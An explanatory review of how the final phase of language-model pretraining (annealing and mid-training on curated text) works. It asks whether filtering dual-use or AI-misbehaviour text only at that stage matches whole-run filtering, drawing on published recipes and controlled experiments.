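# Filtering training data only at the end of pretraining: what annealing and mid-training on curated text change in a language model

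## What the final phase of pretraining is, and in what sense it filters data

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The first and by far the longest stage of building one is pretraining, during which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it web pages. Many developers now end pretraining with a short phase on curated text instead of using one mixture throughout, and they slow the learning down during this phase. The final phase partly filters the data, because it leaves out or reduces some kinds of text, but only after the model has already trained on them.

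Filters matter to AI safety because a model learns from whatever its training data contains, including material on dual-use biology and stories in which AI systems misbehave. The thorough remedy is whole-run filtering, which removes such text from all of pretraining. Removing it only from the final phase would take much less compute to try and to revise, but it is an open question whether this changes what a model knows and how it tends to behave in the way that whole-run filtering does.

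### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, computes how a small change in each of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) would alter that average, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it:

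$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, which scales each update. Practical optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate has the same role. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a model with 405 billion weights this way on 15.6 trillion tokens. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which they can later continue training, possibly on different text.

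Post-training comes after this phase. For Llama 3, it consisted of several rounds of training on instructions paired with good answers and on human preferences between answers. This turned a model that continues text into an assistant that follows requests.

### The learning rate and the end of the run

Developers change the learning rate over the run according to a schedule. Two schedules are in common use, and both begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from zero to a peak. Under the cosine schedule the rate then sinks along a smooth curve for the rest of training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula, with $T$ for the total number of steps and $T_w$ for the warmup steps:

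$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi (t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right)$$

Because $T$ appears in the formula, developers have to fix the length of the run before the descent begins. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule avoids this. After the warmup, the rate stays constant for most of the run, then drops towards zero in a last stretch called the decay or cooldown. As *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) points out, developers can extend a WSD run by returning to the checkpoint just before the decay and continuing at the old rate, whereas extending a cosine run may mean restarting from scratch or raising a rate that has already fallen, which risks loss spikes and forgetting.

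The decay has no agreed length. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) puts it at around 20% of training. In a test on small models, *IMU-1* (2026) found that a 20% decay reached the same training loss as the cosine schedule, 3.125, while decays of 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172. Oddly, the 10% decay did worse than no decay at all, which ended at 3.188, so the smaller differences in this test deserve little weight.

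The loss stays fairly high while the learning rate is constant, then drops sharply once the rate falls. Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explains this by comparing the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high rate, the weights bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly downstream. Lowering the rate damps the bouncing and lets the weights settle near the river, so part of the sudden improvement is progress from earlier in the run that the bouncing had hidden.

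The learning-rate schedule affects how much a change of data near the end can alter the model. The learning rate summed over a part of the run is a crude measure of how far that part can move the weights. The last tenth of the steps contributes less than 0.2% of the total under a cosine curve that ends at zero, but about 5% under WSD with a linear decay over that tenth. WSD also reduces the compute needed to compare late changes, since developers can start several final phases from one checkpoint, each on its own data mixture.

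### Annealing, mid-training and other names

Strictly, annealing means lowering the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, but many authors use the word to cover the change of data as well. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes annealing as resumed training on a small, high-quality dataset with a linearly falling learning rate. Mid-training usually means a separate stage between general pretraining and post-training, in which the model still learns by next-token prediction but on curated or specialised text.

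In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain that developers apply "mid-training" to quite different things, such as adding multilingual and long-context data for one model and a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data mixture for another. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that the term has no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general pretraining text.

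Several developers treat annealing and mid-training as the same thing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 models, also calls mid-training the annealing phase. It takes 5–10% of the training computation and lowers the learning rate linearly to zero. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) has a single "Mid-training & Annealing phase". IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* also counts extending a model's context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) as mid-training. However, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the next OLMo generation, makes that extension a separate stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, after 100 billion tokens of mid-training.

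All of these can be called the "final phase", meaning the last part of pretraining, usually a few percent to about ten percent of the tokens, which uses a different data mixture from the rest. Continued pretraining, by contrast, is further next-token training of a model whose pretraining is already finished, often entirely on text from one field. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of mid-training, where the share of general text falls to zero.

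### Quality, topic and the share of each source

Filtering also covers different operations. Quality filtering selects text for usefulness or clarity, whatever its topic, and can discard most of a dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used web dataset, retains 2.1% of its original pool. Some developers tighten this filter as training goes on. The multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), for example, trained first on the best-rated 33% of one web dataset and in a later stage on the best-rated 10%.

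Target filtering removes text about one chosen topic, regardless of its quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dual-use biology out of a model by compiling a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and flagging every document containing at least two of them. This filter flags a careful virology paper and lets through a page of garbled advertising, whereas a quality filter would do the opposite. Developers can apply both kinds of filter to the same data. For Llama 3, Meta's team removed websites likely to contain unsafe content and ranked the remaining pages for quality in separate steps.

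Curating for quality may even increase the share of text that a target filter is meant to remove, in this case dual-use biology. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the documents in the general web data that O'Brien and colleagues used, but 9.36% of those in their curated final mixture, probably because academic sources supplied about 30% of that mixture's tokens.

A typical final mixture leaves out some text, adds other text, and upweights some sources, which means giving them more than their natural share of the tokens. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues kept only web pages that passed a stricter quality filter, upweighted encyclopedias and academic papers, and added synthetic mathematics problems that the general phase had lacked. When a model changes after such a phase, any of these three operations could be the cause.

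Filtering and upweighting are hard to separate even in principle. A run has a fixed number of tokens, so something has to replace whatever a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Upweighting some data also reduces the share of the rest. General web text fell from all of the earlier phase to half of their final mixture, so a subject found only on ordinary web pages would lose half its share even if no filter targeted it.

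A final phase doesn't have to leave out harmful text either. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the final cooldown brings back all the documents a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, each with a written reflection attached. The loss applies only to the reflections, with the documents as context.

### Four possible runs and a worked example

A developer with a target filter can apply it to general pretraining, the final phase, both, or neither, which makes four possible runs. To compare the amount of target text in each, we can use realistic figures from *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion general tokens and then 50 billion final tokens. The flagged share was 8.42% in general pretraining and 9.36% in the final phase.

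Those shares are percentages of documents, but the length of each training phase is measured in tokens. If flagged text makes up about the same share of tokens, the general phase contains about 42.1 billion flagged tokens (0.0842 × 500 billion) and the final phase about 4.7 billion (0.0936 × 50 billion), for a total of about 46.8 billion.

| Run | General pretraining | Final phase | Flagged tokens in training |
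|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | unfiltered | unfiltered | 46.8 billion |
| Final-phase filtering | unfiltered | filtered | 42.1 billion |
| General phase filtered only | filtered | unfiltered | 4.7 billion |
| Whole-run filtering | filtered | filtered | close to none |

Final-phase filtering therefore removes 10% of the flagged tokens, and the model still trains on about 42 billion of them.

The share of flagged tokens that the filter removes depends on how long the flagged documents in the final phase are. Documents average about 1,220 tokens in the general phase but only about 560 in the final mixture, because many of the documents there are short abstracts and exercises. If the flagged documents in the final phase were as long as ordinary web pages, the filter would remove roughly 19% of all flagged tokens. If they were as short as the average academic text in that mixture, it would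 remove about 7%, so most of the flagged text stays in the run in either case.

The comparison that answers the question is between final-phase filtering and whole-run filtering, with the unfiltered run as the baseline for both. For any measure $M$, such as the score on a biology test, the share of the whole-run effect that the late filter achieves is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{none}} - M_{\text{final}}}{M_{\text{none}} - M_{\text{whole}}}$$

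With invented scores of 50% without filtering, 30% with whole-run filtering and 48% with final-phase filtering, $R$ is 0.1. A value near 1 would mean that final-phase filtering lowers the score about as much as whole-run filtering.

The difference between the third run in the table and whole-run filtering measures the effect of introducing the target text only at the end of pretraining. The effect of final-phase filtering may be different, because the model has already trained on 42 billion tokens of that text.

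### Two opposing expectations

If what a model knows about a topic depends on how much text about it the model has trained on, $R$ should be small. Removing a tenth of that text should have at most about a tenth of the effect of removing all of it, and probably less, since the first billion tokens on a subject usually teach more than the last. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives this view some support. It compares a model with 650 million weights, trained without viral proteins, with an unfiltered one every 25,000 steps, up to step 150,000. The gap in loss on viral sequences widened at every comparison, while the loss on other sequences rose by less than 0.006. A filter that starts near the end of training has very little time to open such a gap. The parallel is loose, though, because the filtered protein model had no earlier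 viral training to lose.

The data may have a larger effect because it comes late in training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, observe that the loss falls much faster while the learning rate decays, and that developers therefore place their most valuable text there. In their experiments with small models, scarce mathematics text was about 28 times as effective when the decay was confined to the last tenth of training as when it was spread over the whole run. If late tokens have that much more effect, the 4.7 billion flagged tokens in the final phase could influence the model far more than their 10% share suggests, and so could removing them.

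The second expectation needs more assumptions than the first. According to Wen, some of the rapid fall in loss comes from earlier learning that only then becomes visible, and would happen whatever the final text was. Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of computer code late in training could not make up for introducing it late. Most of this evidence also concerns adding text rather than leaving it out. Leaving text out produces no gradient to reverse what the model has already learned from the other 42 billion tokens. For final-phase filtering to have a large effect, that learning would have to fade or be overwritten by other text during the last 50 billion tokens.

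## What developers report about their final training phases

Several developers have published how they ran the last part of pretraining, and some list the share of every source. Their recipes show how much text a final phase leaves out in practice, and why. This evidence is observational, because each team changed several things at once to get the best model it could, and none set out to measure what happens when a topic is missing.

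### Llama 3

Meta's recipe of July 2024 ends with a very short annealing phase. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* divides the pretraining of the 405-billion-parameter model into three stages. In the first, Meta raised the learning rate to 8 × 10⁻⁵ over 8,000 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that value. Along the way, the team added non-English text, mathematical text and more recent web pages to the mixture, and cut back sources it had come to consider poor. The second stage, of about 800 billion tokens, raised the context length from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps.

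Annealing took up only the last 40 million tokens, or about one token in every 390,000. During this phase, the team lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and gave more weight to very high-quality sources, then averaged the phase's checkpoints to produce the final model. The team does not name any source it dropped for annealing, but it did exclude the training sets of common benchmarks so that the model's scores would reflect general ability rather than practice on similar questions.

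Meta's reported gains from annealing come from a separate test that included the training sets of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. A model with 8 billion weights improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The model with 405 billion weights barely improved, and Meta's team concluded that it already reasoned well enough to do without practice problems. The released models were not annealed on these training sets, so the test is weak evidence of what annealing did for them.

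Another possible explanation for the missing gain is that the final phase was too short, and its learning rate too low, for the choice of text to matter much. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) points out that 40 million tokens at 16 million tokens per batch amount to about three updates, at a learning rate that starts at 8 × 10⁻⁷ and falls to zero. By the crude measure of summed learning rate, that is less than a ten-millionth of the run. This explanation assumes that Meta tested the large model on the same schedule it used for the release, which Meta's description of the test doesn't confirm. If Meta did, the result isn't evidence that large models are insensitive to late data.

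### OLMo 2

The OLMo 2 models of November 2024 had a much longer final phase, which Walsh and colleagues describe in more detail. The model with 7 billion weights first trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Its learning rate peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and followed a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. The team left the curve when the rate was about a fifth of its peak, then lowered the rate linearly to zero over 50 billion tokens of a new mixture. On the summed measure, this phase was about 0.2% of the run, tens of thousands of times the figure for Llama 3.

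The team ran the phase three times from the same checkpoint, shuffling the data differently each time, and averaged the three resulting models. For the model with 13 billion weights, the team completed the cosine curve at 5 trillion tokens, ran three final phases of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, and averaged all four resulting models. Averaging usually helped a little. In trials with six mixtures, the model averaged from three runs matched or beat the best single run on nearly every test, but with one mixture the mathematics score dropped from 60.5 to 43.0.

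Filtered web pages made up 47% of the 50-billion-token mixture. Mathematics, most of it synthetic, made up 21%, and FLAN, a collection of tasks with their answers, made up 17%. The rest came from encyclopedias (7%), academic papers (6%) and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums (2%). The share of encyclopedias rose about 75-fold from 0.1% in the earlier mixture, and the share of academic papers rose fourfold.

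The stricter quality filter kept 752 billion of the 3.71 trillion web tokens, about a fifth. The mixture also dropped four entire sources: a large collection of computer code, the arXiv science papers, and two collections of mathematical text and proofs. Together they had supplied 3.3% of the earlier tokens. New mathematics data partly replaced the old, but almost no ordinary program code remained.

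The average score across nine benchmarks rose from 50.6 to 61.2 for the smaller model and from 56.5 to 66.8 for the larger one, but the gains varied widely between benchmarks. The smaller model improved most on GSM8K, from 24.1 to 67.5. Walsh and colleagues had put the GSM8K training questions into the mixture, along with thousands of copies with changed numbers, so the new text resembled this test more than the others. The same model's score on HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, rose only from 81.3 to 83.8.

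### Trying out a data source with a short anneal

Developers test candidate datasets with small trial anneals because repeating a full final phase for each one would be too expensive. They take a partly or fully pretrained checkpoint, train it briefly on a mix of the candidate source and ordinary training data while lowering the learning rate to zero, and test the result. For Llama 3, Meta's team ran these trials on a half-trained model with 8 billion weights, using 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new source. That is a thousand times as many tokens as the largest model's annealing phase used.

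Walsh and colleagues shortened the procedure further and named it "microannealing". They combined roughly equal amounts of specialised and general text, and some runs used less than a billion tokens. Their 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three final runs behind the smaller OLMo 2 model.

In one experiment, training on about 200 million tokens of mathematics within a run of 576 million tokens raised a model's score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5 to 63.5. Diluting the same mathematics to about a tenth of a longer run gave 61.0, and repeating it twice gave 66.0. With only 200 questions, a score near 65 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the differences among these three results could easily be noise, but the jump from 28.5 is far too large to be.

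Another microanneal tested the format of the text. Training on word problems with answers written as program code lowered the score slightly, to 25.0. The team then had a language model rewrite the problems and answers in ordinary language, and training on that version raised the score to 65.5. A filter that selects by topic would not distinguish the two versions, despite their opposite effects.

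The *Marin 8B Retrospective*, by the open model-building project Marin, reports less success with the method. In each trial, the team drew 30% of the training data from a well-regarded source such as Wikipedia or arXiv. The model then predicted similar text better, but it did no better on benchmark tasks than a control that continued on the unchanged mixture. The team attributes this to the many multiple-choice questions and similar exercises on ordinary web pages, which encyclopedias and papers lack. Scores improved when the FLAN instruction dataset made up half of the 30%, but the model again fell behind the control when FLAN made up all of it.

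Marin's result matters for filtering because it shows that replacing ordinary web text can make a model lose something that nobody meant to remove. The trial anneals these teams describe all test sources they might add, but the same method would work for a source or topic they might leave out, with a similar amount of compute.

### Longer final phases since 2025

Final phases have mostly grown since then, and they now vary more in form. Ettinger and colleagues extended OLMo 3's context length only after its 100 billion tokens of mid-training, so that change, at least, doesn't affect comparisons between the checkpoints before and after mid-training.

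The Marin team kept training its model, which has 8 billion weights, after what it had expected to be the final phase. It first trained the model on 3.78 trillion tokens. It then ran a cooldown of 1 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and replacing the ordinary web pages with better-rated ones. When it found that it had time for more training, it raised the rate back to the peak, switched to another web dataset called Nemotron-CC, and trained on 6.3 trillion more tokens. A second cooldown of 1.34 trillion tokens followed, and then about 0.3 trillion tokens at a constant low rate. If the team had filtered a hazardous topic out of the first cooldown's data, the 6.3 trillion tokens of web text that came next could have reintroduced it.

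Solar Open 2 comes closest to pure filtering at the end. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained on 10 trillion tokens, filtered the same corpus again at a much higher quality threshold, and trained on 1 trillion tokens of what was left. They then used 0.9 trillion tokens to extend the context length and add reasoning and agent data, and averaged four checkpoints.

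The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, followed by two stages of mid-training with 850 billion and 100 billion tokens. The first stage was 90% new material, largely textbooks, papers and code that other models had rewritten as problems, solutions and tutorials. The other 10% was high-quality pretraining text, included to preserve what the model already knew. At the start of each stage, the learning rate rose from zero to 5% of its pretraining peak. Reflection chose that level after a series of trials, to balance learning the new data against forgetting the old.

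Developers also disagree about learning-rate decay. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model Soofi S was trained with a decaying learning rate for about 5 trillion tokens, then at a constant low rate for 1.58 trillion. The team then lowered the rate to zero over another 0.3 trillion tokens, but discarded the result because the benchmarks showed no clear gain. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that, except for the smallest, finish pretraining at the peak learning rate. Their developers average the last checkpoints instead of lowering the rate.

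| Model | Tokens before the final phase | Tokens in the final phase | Main changes | What left the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6 trillion | 40 million | Best sources upweighted; rate to zero | No source named |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9 trillion | 50 billion, three times | Mathematics, task data and reference works added or upweighted; rate to zero | Four-fifths of web text; most code; three science and mathematics sources |
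| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 100 billion three times, 300 billion once | As for the 7B model | As for the 7B model |
| Marin 8B (second cooldown) | 11.1 trillion | About 1.6 trillion | 30% of tokens from selected sources; rate to 1% of its peak | Nothing substantial |
| Solar Open 2 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion, then 0.9 trillion | Stricter quality filter; then longer context, reasoning and agent data | Web and other text below the new threshold |
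| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 850 billion, then 100 billion | 90% new data in the first stage; longer context | Most of the pretraining mixture |

### Removing text and diluting it

Many final mixtures make a kind of text rarer without removing it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training phase that kept half of the sampling weight on the pretraining mixture, so everything in that mixture kept at least about half its former share. The phase lasted 1.26 trillion tokens per model, about 630 billion of them from the pretraining mixture. If 8.42% of that text had been dual-use biology, the rate O'Brien and colleagues found in their web data, the phase would have included about 53 billion tokens of it. That is more than the 42 billion in the entire general phase of O'Brien and colleagues' training.

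Marin's second cooldown also reduced the share of web data in its training mix. Nemotron-CC sorts web pages into quality tiers, and the cooldown kept all of them, even the lowest. The tiers rated below medium still supplied about 19% of all tokens.

For OLMo 2 and Solar Open 2, developers removed text based on its quality. One of the two classifiers used to filter web pages for OLMo 2 gives higher scores to pages with academic topics and polished writing. Academic papers also rose from 1.5% of the general mixture to 19.4% of the 300-billion-token mixture. Together, these changes may have increased the share of advanced biology, as academic sources seem to have done in O'Brien and colleagues' final mixture. The filter could also have accidentally reduced the amount of text about misbehaving AI systems, since much of it appears in fiction and forum discussions, which probably scored lower.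 Both effects are guesses based on how the classifier works, because Walsh and colleagues designed their comparisons around benchmark scores.

Beam's first stage replaced most of the earlier mixture but may still have covered the same subjects. Its developers had models turn web pages, academic papers, textbooks and code repositories into exercises and explanations. They paid particular attention to specialised topics that the data had covered poorly. A hazardous subject could therefore reappear in a clearer and more instructive form than on the original page.

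Neither Meta nor Marin reports excluding text from the final phase because it covered a hazardous subject or AI. The OLMo 2 mid-training recipe filters text by web quality, mathematical content, votes on forum answers and overlap with test questions. Marin's retrospective doesn't mention filtering for hazardous topics or text about AI at any stage. These omissions are weak evidence that no such filtering took place, because a team may apply a filter without publishing it. Marin's team also took its web datasets from other groups, whose own filters could have removed such text earlier.

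### When developers filter for safety

The developers who discuss safety filtering place it before the final phase. Meta applied its website filter for Llama 3 while assembling the web data, before training began. The filter covered unsafe content, adult sites, and sites likely to contain large amounts of personal information. Meta built similar filters for its non-English data and added further safety measures in post-training.

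Meta's filter worked at the level of whole websites, so it would remove a site devoted to harmful material but miss a hazardous paper on a respectable site. Within those limits, it filtered the web data for the whole training run, because pages excluded from the pool couldn't appear in the annealing mixture either.

Reflection also filters harmful content and personal information in pretraining and trains the model to handle harmful requests in post-training, according to the introduction to its report on Beam. It checked its quality classifier against a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, presumably to make sure the classifier judged the writing rather than the subject. That would leave hazardous topics to a separate filter.

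A filter applied to pretraining data doesn't cover new data added in a later phase. In Beam's first mid-training stage, 90% of the data was new. To filter more than the general phase, its developers would also have to screen this new data, including any text that models generated from the original sources.

### What recipes cannot show

Even with a complete recipe, readers can't tell which of its changes produced a result. For the larger LLM-jp-4 model, the learning rate stayed constant through the first two stages of mid-training and fell to zero only in the third, when the context length was also at its longest. Meta also annealed Llama 3 at its full context length. A difference between the checkpoints before and after such a stage could come from the new text, the lower learning rate, the longer documents or some combination.

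The size of a reported gain also depends on the starting point. Walsh and colleagues trained models at several peak learning rates, then lowered the rate to zero. Models trained at higher rates were worse before the final phase and improved by correspondingly more during it, so all the models ended at about the same loss. A gain measured over the final phase therefore can't be attributed entirely to its data.

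OLMo 2 includes a useful control for capability, in which the team annealed the same checkpoint for 50 billion tokens on the unchanged pretraining mixture and, in separate runs, on curated mixtures. Lowering the learning rate without changing the data raised the average on multiple-choice tests from 69.6 to 74.0, while a mixture with better web pages, mathematics and task data raised it to 75.7. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without curation. On the GSM8K questions, the unchanged mixture brought no improvement, so the gain came from the added data.

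Changes in how well a model predicts objectionable text are easy to misread. During an early cooldown, Marin's team saw its model get worse at predicting text from 4chan and from a collection of misogynist forums, although the training mixture had not changed. The team traced this to a formatting difference, not a loss of knowledge about toxic material. Some of the test texts ended with a space, which the training texts did not, and the lower learning rate had made the model assign less probability to a space there.

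Testing whether final-phase filtering changes hazardous knowledge or behaviour would require two models that share a checkpoint and a schedule and differ only in whether the final mixture contains the target text. Such pairs exist for other questions. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of Index-1.9B that differ in whether the 400-billion-token decay phase included instruction data. Walsh and colleagues compared the OLMo 2 control with models trained on text of different quality and from different sources, testing general knowledge, reading and mathematics. Neither comparison isolates a hazardous topic or text about AI. Reflection assessed Beam for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control, and rated all of them "Limited". Those ratings apply to the finished model, after filtered pretraining, mid-training and safety training, so there is no way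 to tell how much each stage contributed.

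## Experiments on curated data at the end of training and model capability

Several teams have run controlled experiments that change the data mixture at the end of training while keeping the model, the number of tokens and usually the learning-rate schedule fixed. Almost all of these experiments measure general ability in mathematics, coding and exam questions, so they are evidence about hazardous topics only by analogy.

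### Upweighting small sources at the end

*Does your data spark joy?* (Blakeney, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, on a model with 7 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens. The base mixture combined pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with smaller, subject-specific sources. Upweighting the smaller sources at the end of training raised scores over the base mixture by up to 6.90 points on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects), 8.26 on GSM8K and 6.17 on HumanEval (short programming problems). This made the model roughly as good as Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on twice as many tokens. HumanEval has only 164 problems, far fewer than the other two tests, so the gain there is about ten problems and could be partly luck.

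The team also varied the length of the upweighted phase from 5% to 30% of training. A phase of 10% to 20%, or 100 to 200 billion tokens, best balanced performance on the target benchmarks with general language modelling.

Blakeney and colleagues also removed individual sources from the final phase to see which scores depended on them. This resembles final-phase filtering because the model had already trained on those sources earlier in the run. However, the comparison model trained on an enlarged share of the source being tested, so the difference in scores probably overstates the effect of filtering out a source that appears only at its natural share.

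Liu and colleagues cite another two-phase experiment, *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues, December 2024), which also improved on single-phase training. How to interpret the gains depends partly on when the models were tested, and Liu and colleagues point out that both teams tested theirs straight after pretraining, before any fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples of one task).

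### Curated data under two schedules

The *Index SLM Technical Report*, from the Chinese video company Bilibili, tests whether the benefit of curated data depends on the learning-rate schedule. The team trained one model under the cosine schedule and one under WSD, then repeated both runs with a larger share of curated text in the last 10% of training. They scored each model by its average over six multiple-choice benchmarks in English and Chinese.

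WSD with curated text scored highest, at 38.10, ahead of WSD alone and cosine with curated text. Under the cosine schedule, the model trained with curated text scored slightly lower than the one trained on the unchanged mixture. The schedule alone made little difference in a separate comparison on a 0.1-billion-parameter model, where cosine, linear and WSD schedules reached nearly the same loss and similar benchmark scores.

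Guessing would score about 25 on these tests, so even the best of the four models was weak. The team also describes only one run per configuration, so a slight drop under cosine could easily be noise. The team guesses that a model needs time to adjust to new text, and that the low learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule leaves too little learning for that. If so, a final-phase filter that had no effect in a cosine run might still have one in a WSD run.

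### Which text helps, and how early it has to start

Liu and colleagues compared the effects of five kinds of specialised or better-filtered text. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web dataset. Partway through, they began mixing in one of the five kinds, while control models continued on C4 alone. They then fine-tuned every model on four tasks and measured the loss on held-out examples. The table gives the largest model's results, averaged over five fine-tuning runs per task (lower is better).

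| Text added, with its share of the mixture | Python code | GSM8K | General instructions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (C4 only) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.858 |
| Code, 20% | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.315 | 1.873 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.310 | 1.876 |
| FLAN tasks, 5% | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.316 | 1.856 |
| General knowledge and questions, 20% | 2.174 | 0.943 | 3.315 | 1.856 |
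| Quality-filtered web pages, 20% | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.314 | 1.857 |

Only two combinations of training data and task showed much change. Training on code raised the typical probability the model gave the correct next token from 11.4% to 15.1% on Python, and training on mathematics raised it from 39.0% to 42.7% on GSM8K. Training on better-filtered web pages changed almost nothing on any task.

But the five kinds of text didn't start at the same time. To avoid repeating data, the team introduced code after about 12.6 billion tokens, mathematics after about 42 billion, and the other three after about 84 billion. The kinds that had no effect were also the ones introduced last, although even those began with a third of the run left, earlier than most developers' final phases.

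Liu and colleagues explain the pattern by similarity. For each kind of text they calculated a "proximity advantage", which is how much closer its token frequencies are to the target task than those of C4:

$$PA(M \to T) = \mathrm{prox}(M, T) - \mathrm{prox}(\text{C4}, T)$$

Here $M$ is the added text and $T$ the target task. This figure is based on how often each token occurs, not on word order, yet its correlation with the improvement was 0.87 in the smallest model. The correlation was weaker in the larger models. By analogy, a late filter should have the most effect on subjects with their own vocabulary, such as virology, and less on subjects whose vocabulary overlaps with ordinary prose. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment only added text.

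The team also compared mixing specialised text into the training data with switching to it completely, and mixing gave lower losses. In the model with 160 million weights, the loss on Python after fine-tuning was 2.314 with no code phase, 2.219 after a complete switch to code, and 2.134 with code at 20% of the mixture. The loss on C4, which reflects general prediction, rose from 5.254 with no code phase to 5.369 after the complete switch, but fell to 5.079 with the mixture.

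But the two runs also changed their data at different points in training. The mixed phase began after 12.6 billion tokens, while the switch to unmixed code came after 83 billion. By the end, the mixed run had trained on about 23 billion tokens of code and the other on about 45 billion. The run with more code did worse, but that could be because the code came late rather than because it was unmixed.

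A separate set of runs on the two smallest models suggests that both the timing of the code phase and its share of code matter. Liu and colleagues started the phase at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens and gave code between 10% and 80% of the mixture. An 80% share gave the best overall result when introduced early, but did much worse than a 10% share when introduced at 105 billion tokens. In their conference slides, they list applying the method to larger models as an open question.

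*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tests more finely which text helps at each stage of training. The team resumed a run from its checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% and trained for 10,000 more steps, or 2.5% of the full run. Each time, they moved ten percentage points of the sampling weight from text that a reference model had learned early to text that it had learned at a particular stage. The most useful text changed as training went on, and was close to what the model was learning at the time. Some text was no more useful at a given stage than noise.

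This suggests that a developer can drop well-learned text near the end of training without slowing the model's progress, but it doesn't suggest that the model would then forget that text.

### New skill or familiarity with the test

A higher benchmark score can mean that a model has gained knowledge, or only that it has become familiar with the test's format. A model trained mostly on ordinary prose may be able to produce the right answer to an exam question but fail to pick the matching letter when the question is multiple choice. Much of the text that developers add in the final phase of training consists of questions and answers, so both effects are likely.

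Bilibili's team measured the effect of instruction data by training two models from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps while the learning rate decayed. Both trained on natural text with curated sources upweighted, but one mix also included 7% instruction data, or about 14 billion tokens if the batch size matched the released model's. Bilibili also published scores for the checkpoint it saved before the decay. If both runs started from that checkpoint, comparing its scores with theirs shows how much of the gain came from the decay and how much from the instruction data.

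| Benchmark | Before the decay | After decay on natural text | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.30 | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 48.75 | 61.61 | 78.86 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 32.96 | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| HellaSwag | 59.94 | 63.21 | 57.80 |
| GSM8K | not given | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval | not given | 12.20 | 18.29 |

Learning rate decay on natural text raised the MMLU score by 8.5 points, and the instruction data raised it by another 7.5. The 8.5-point gain includes the effect of the lower learning rate, which accounted for most of the improvement on multiple-choice tests in the OLMo 2 control.

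Instruction data raised scores on exam questions but lowered the HellaSwag score below its level before the decay. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that best continues a short passage, a task close to pretraining. If the instruction data had made the model more knowledgeable in general, its HellaSwag score should have risen or at least held steady. It is more likely that much of the gain on the exam questions came from practice with the format.

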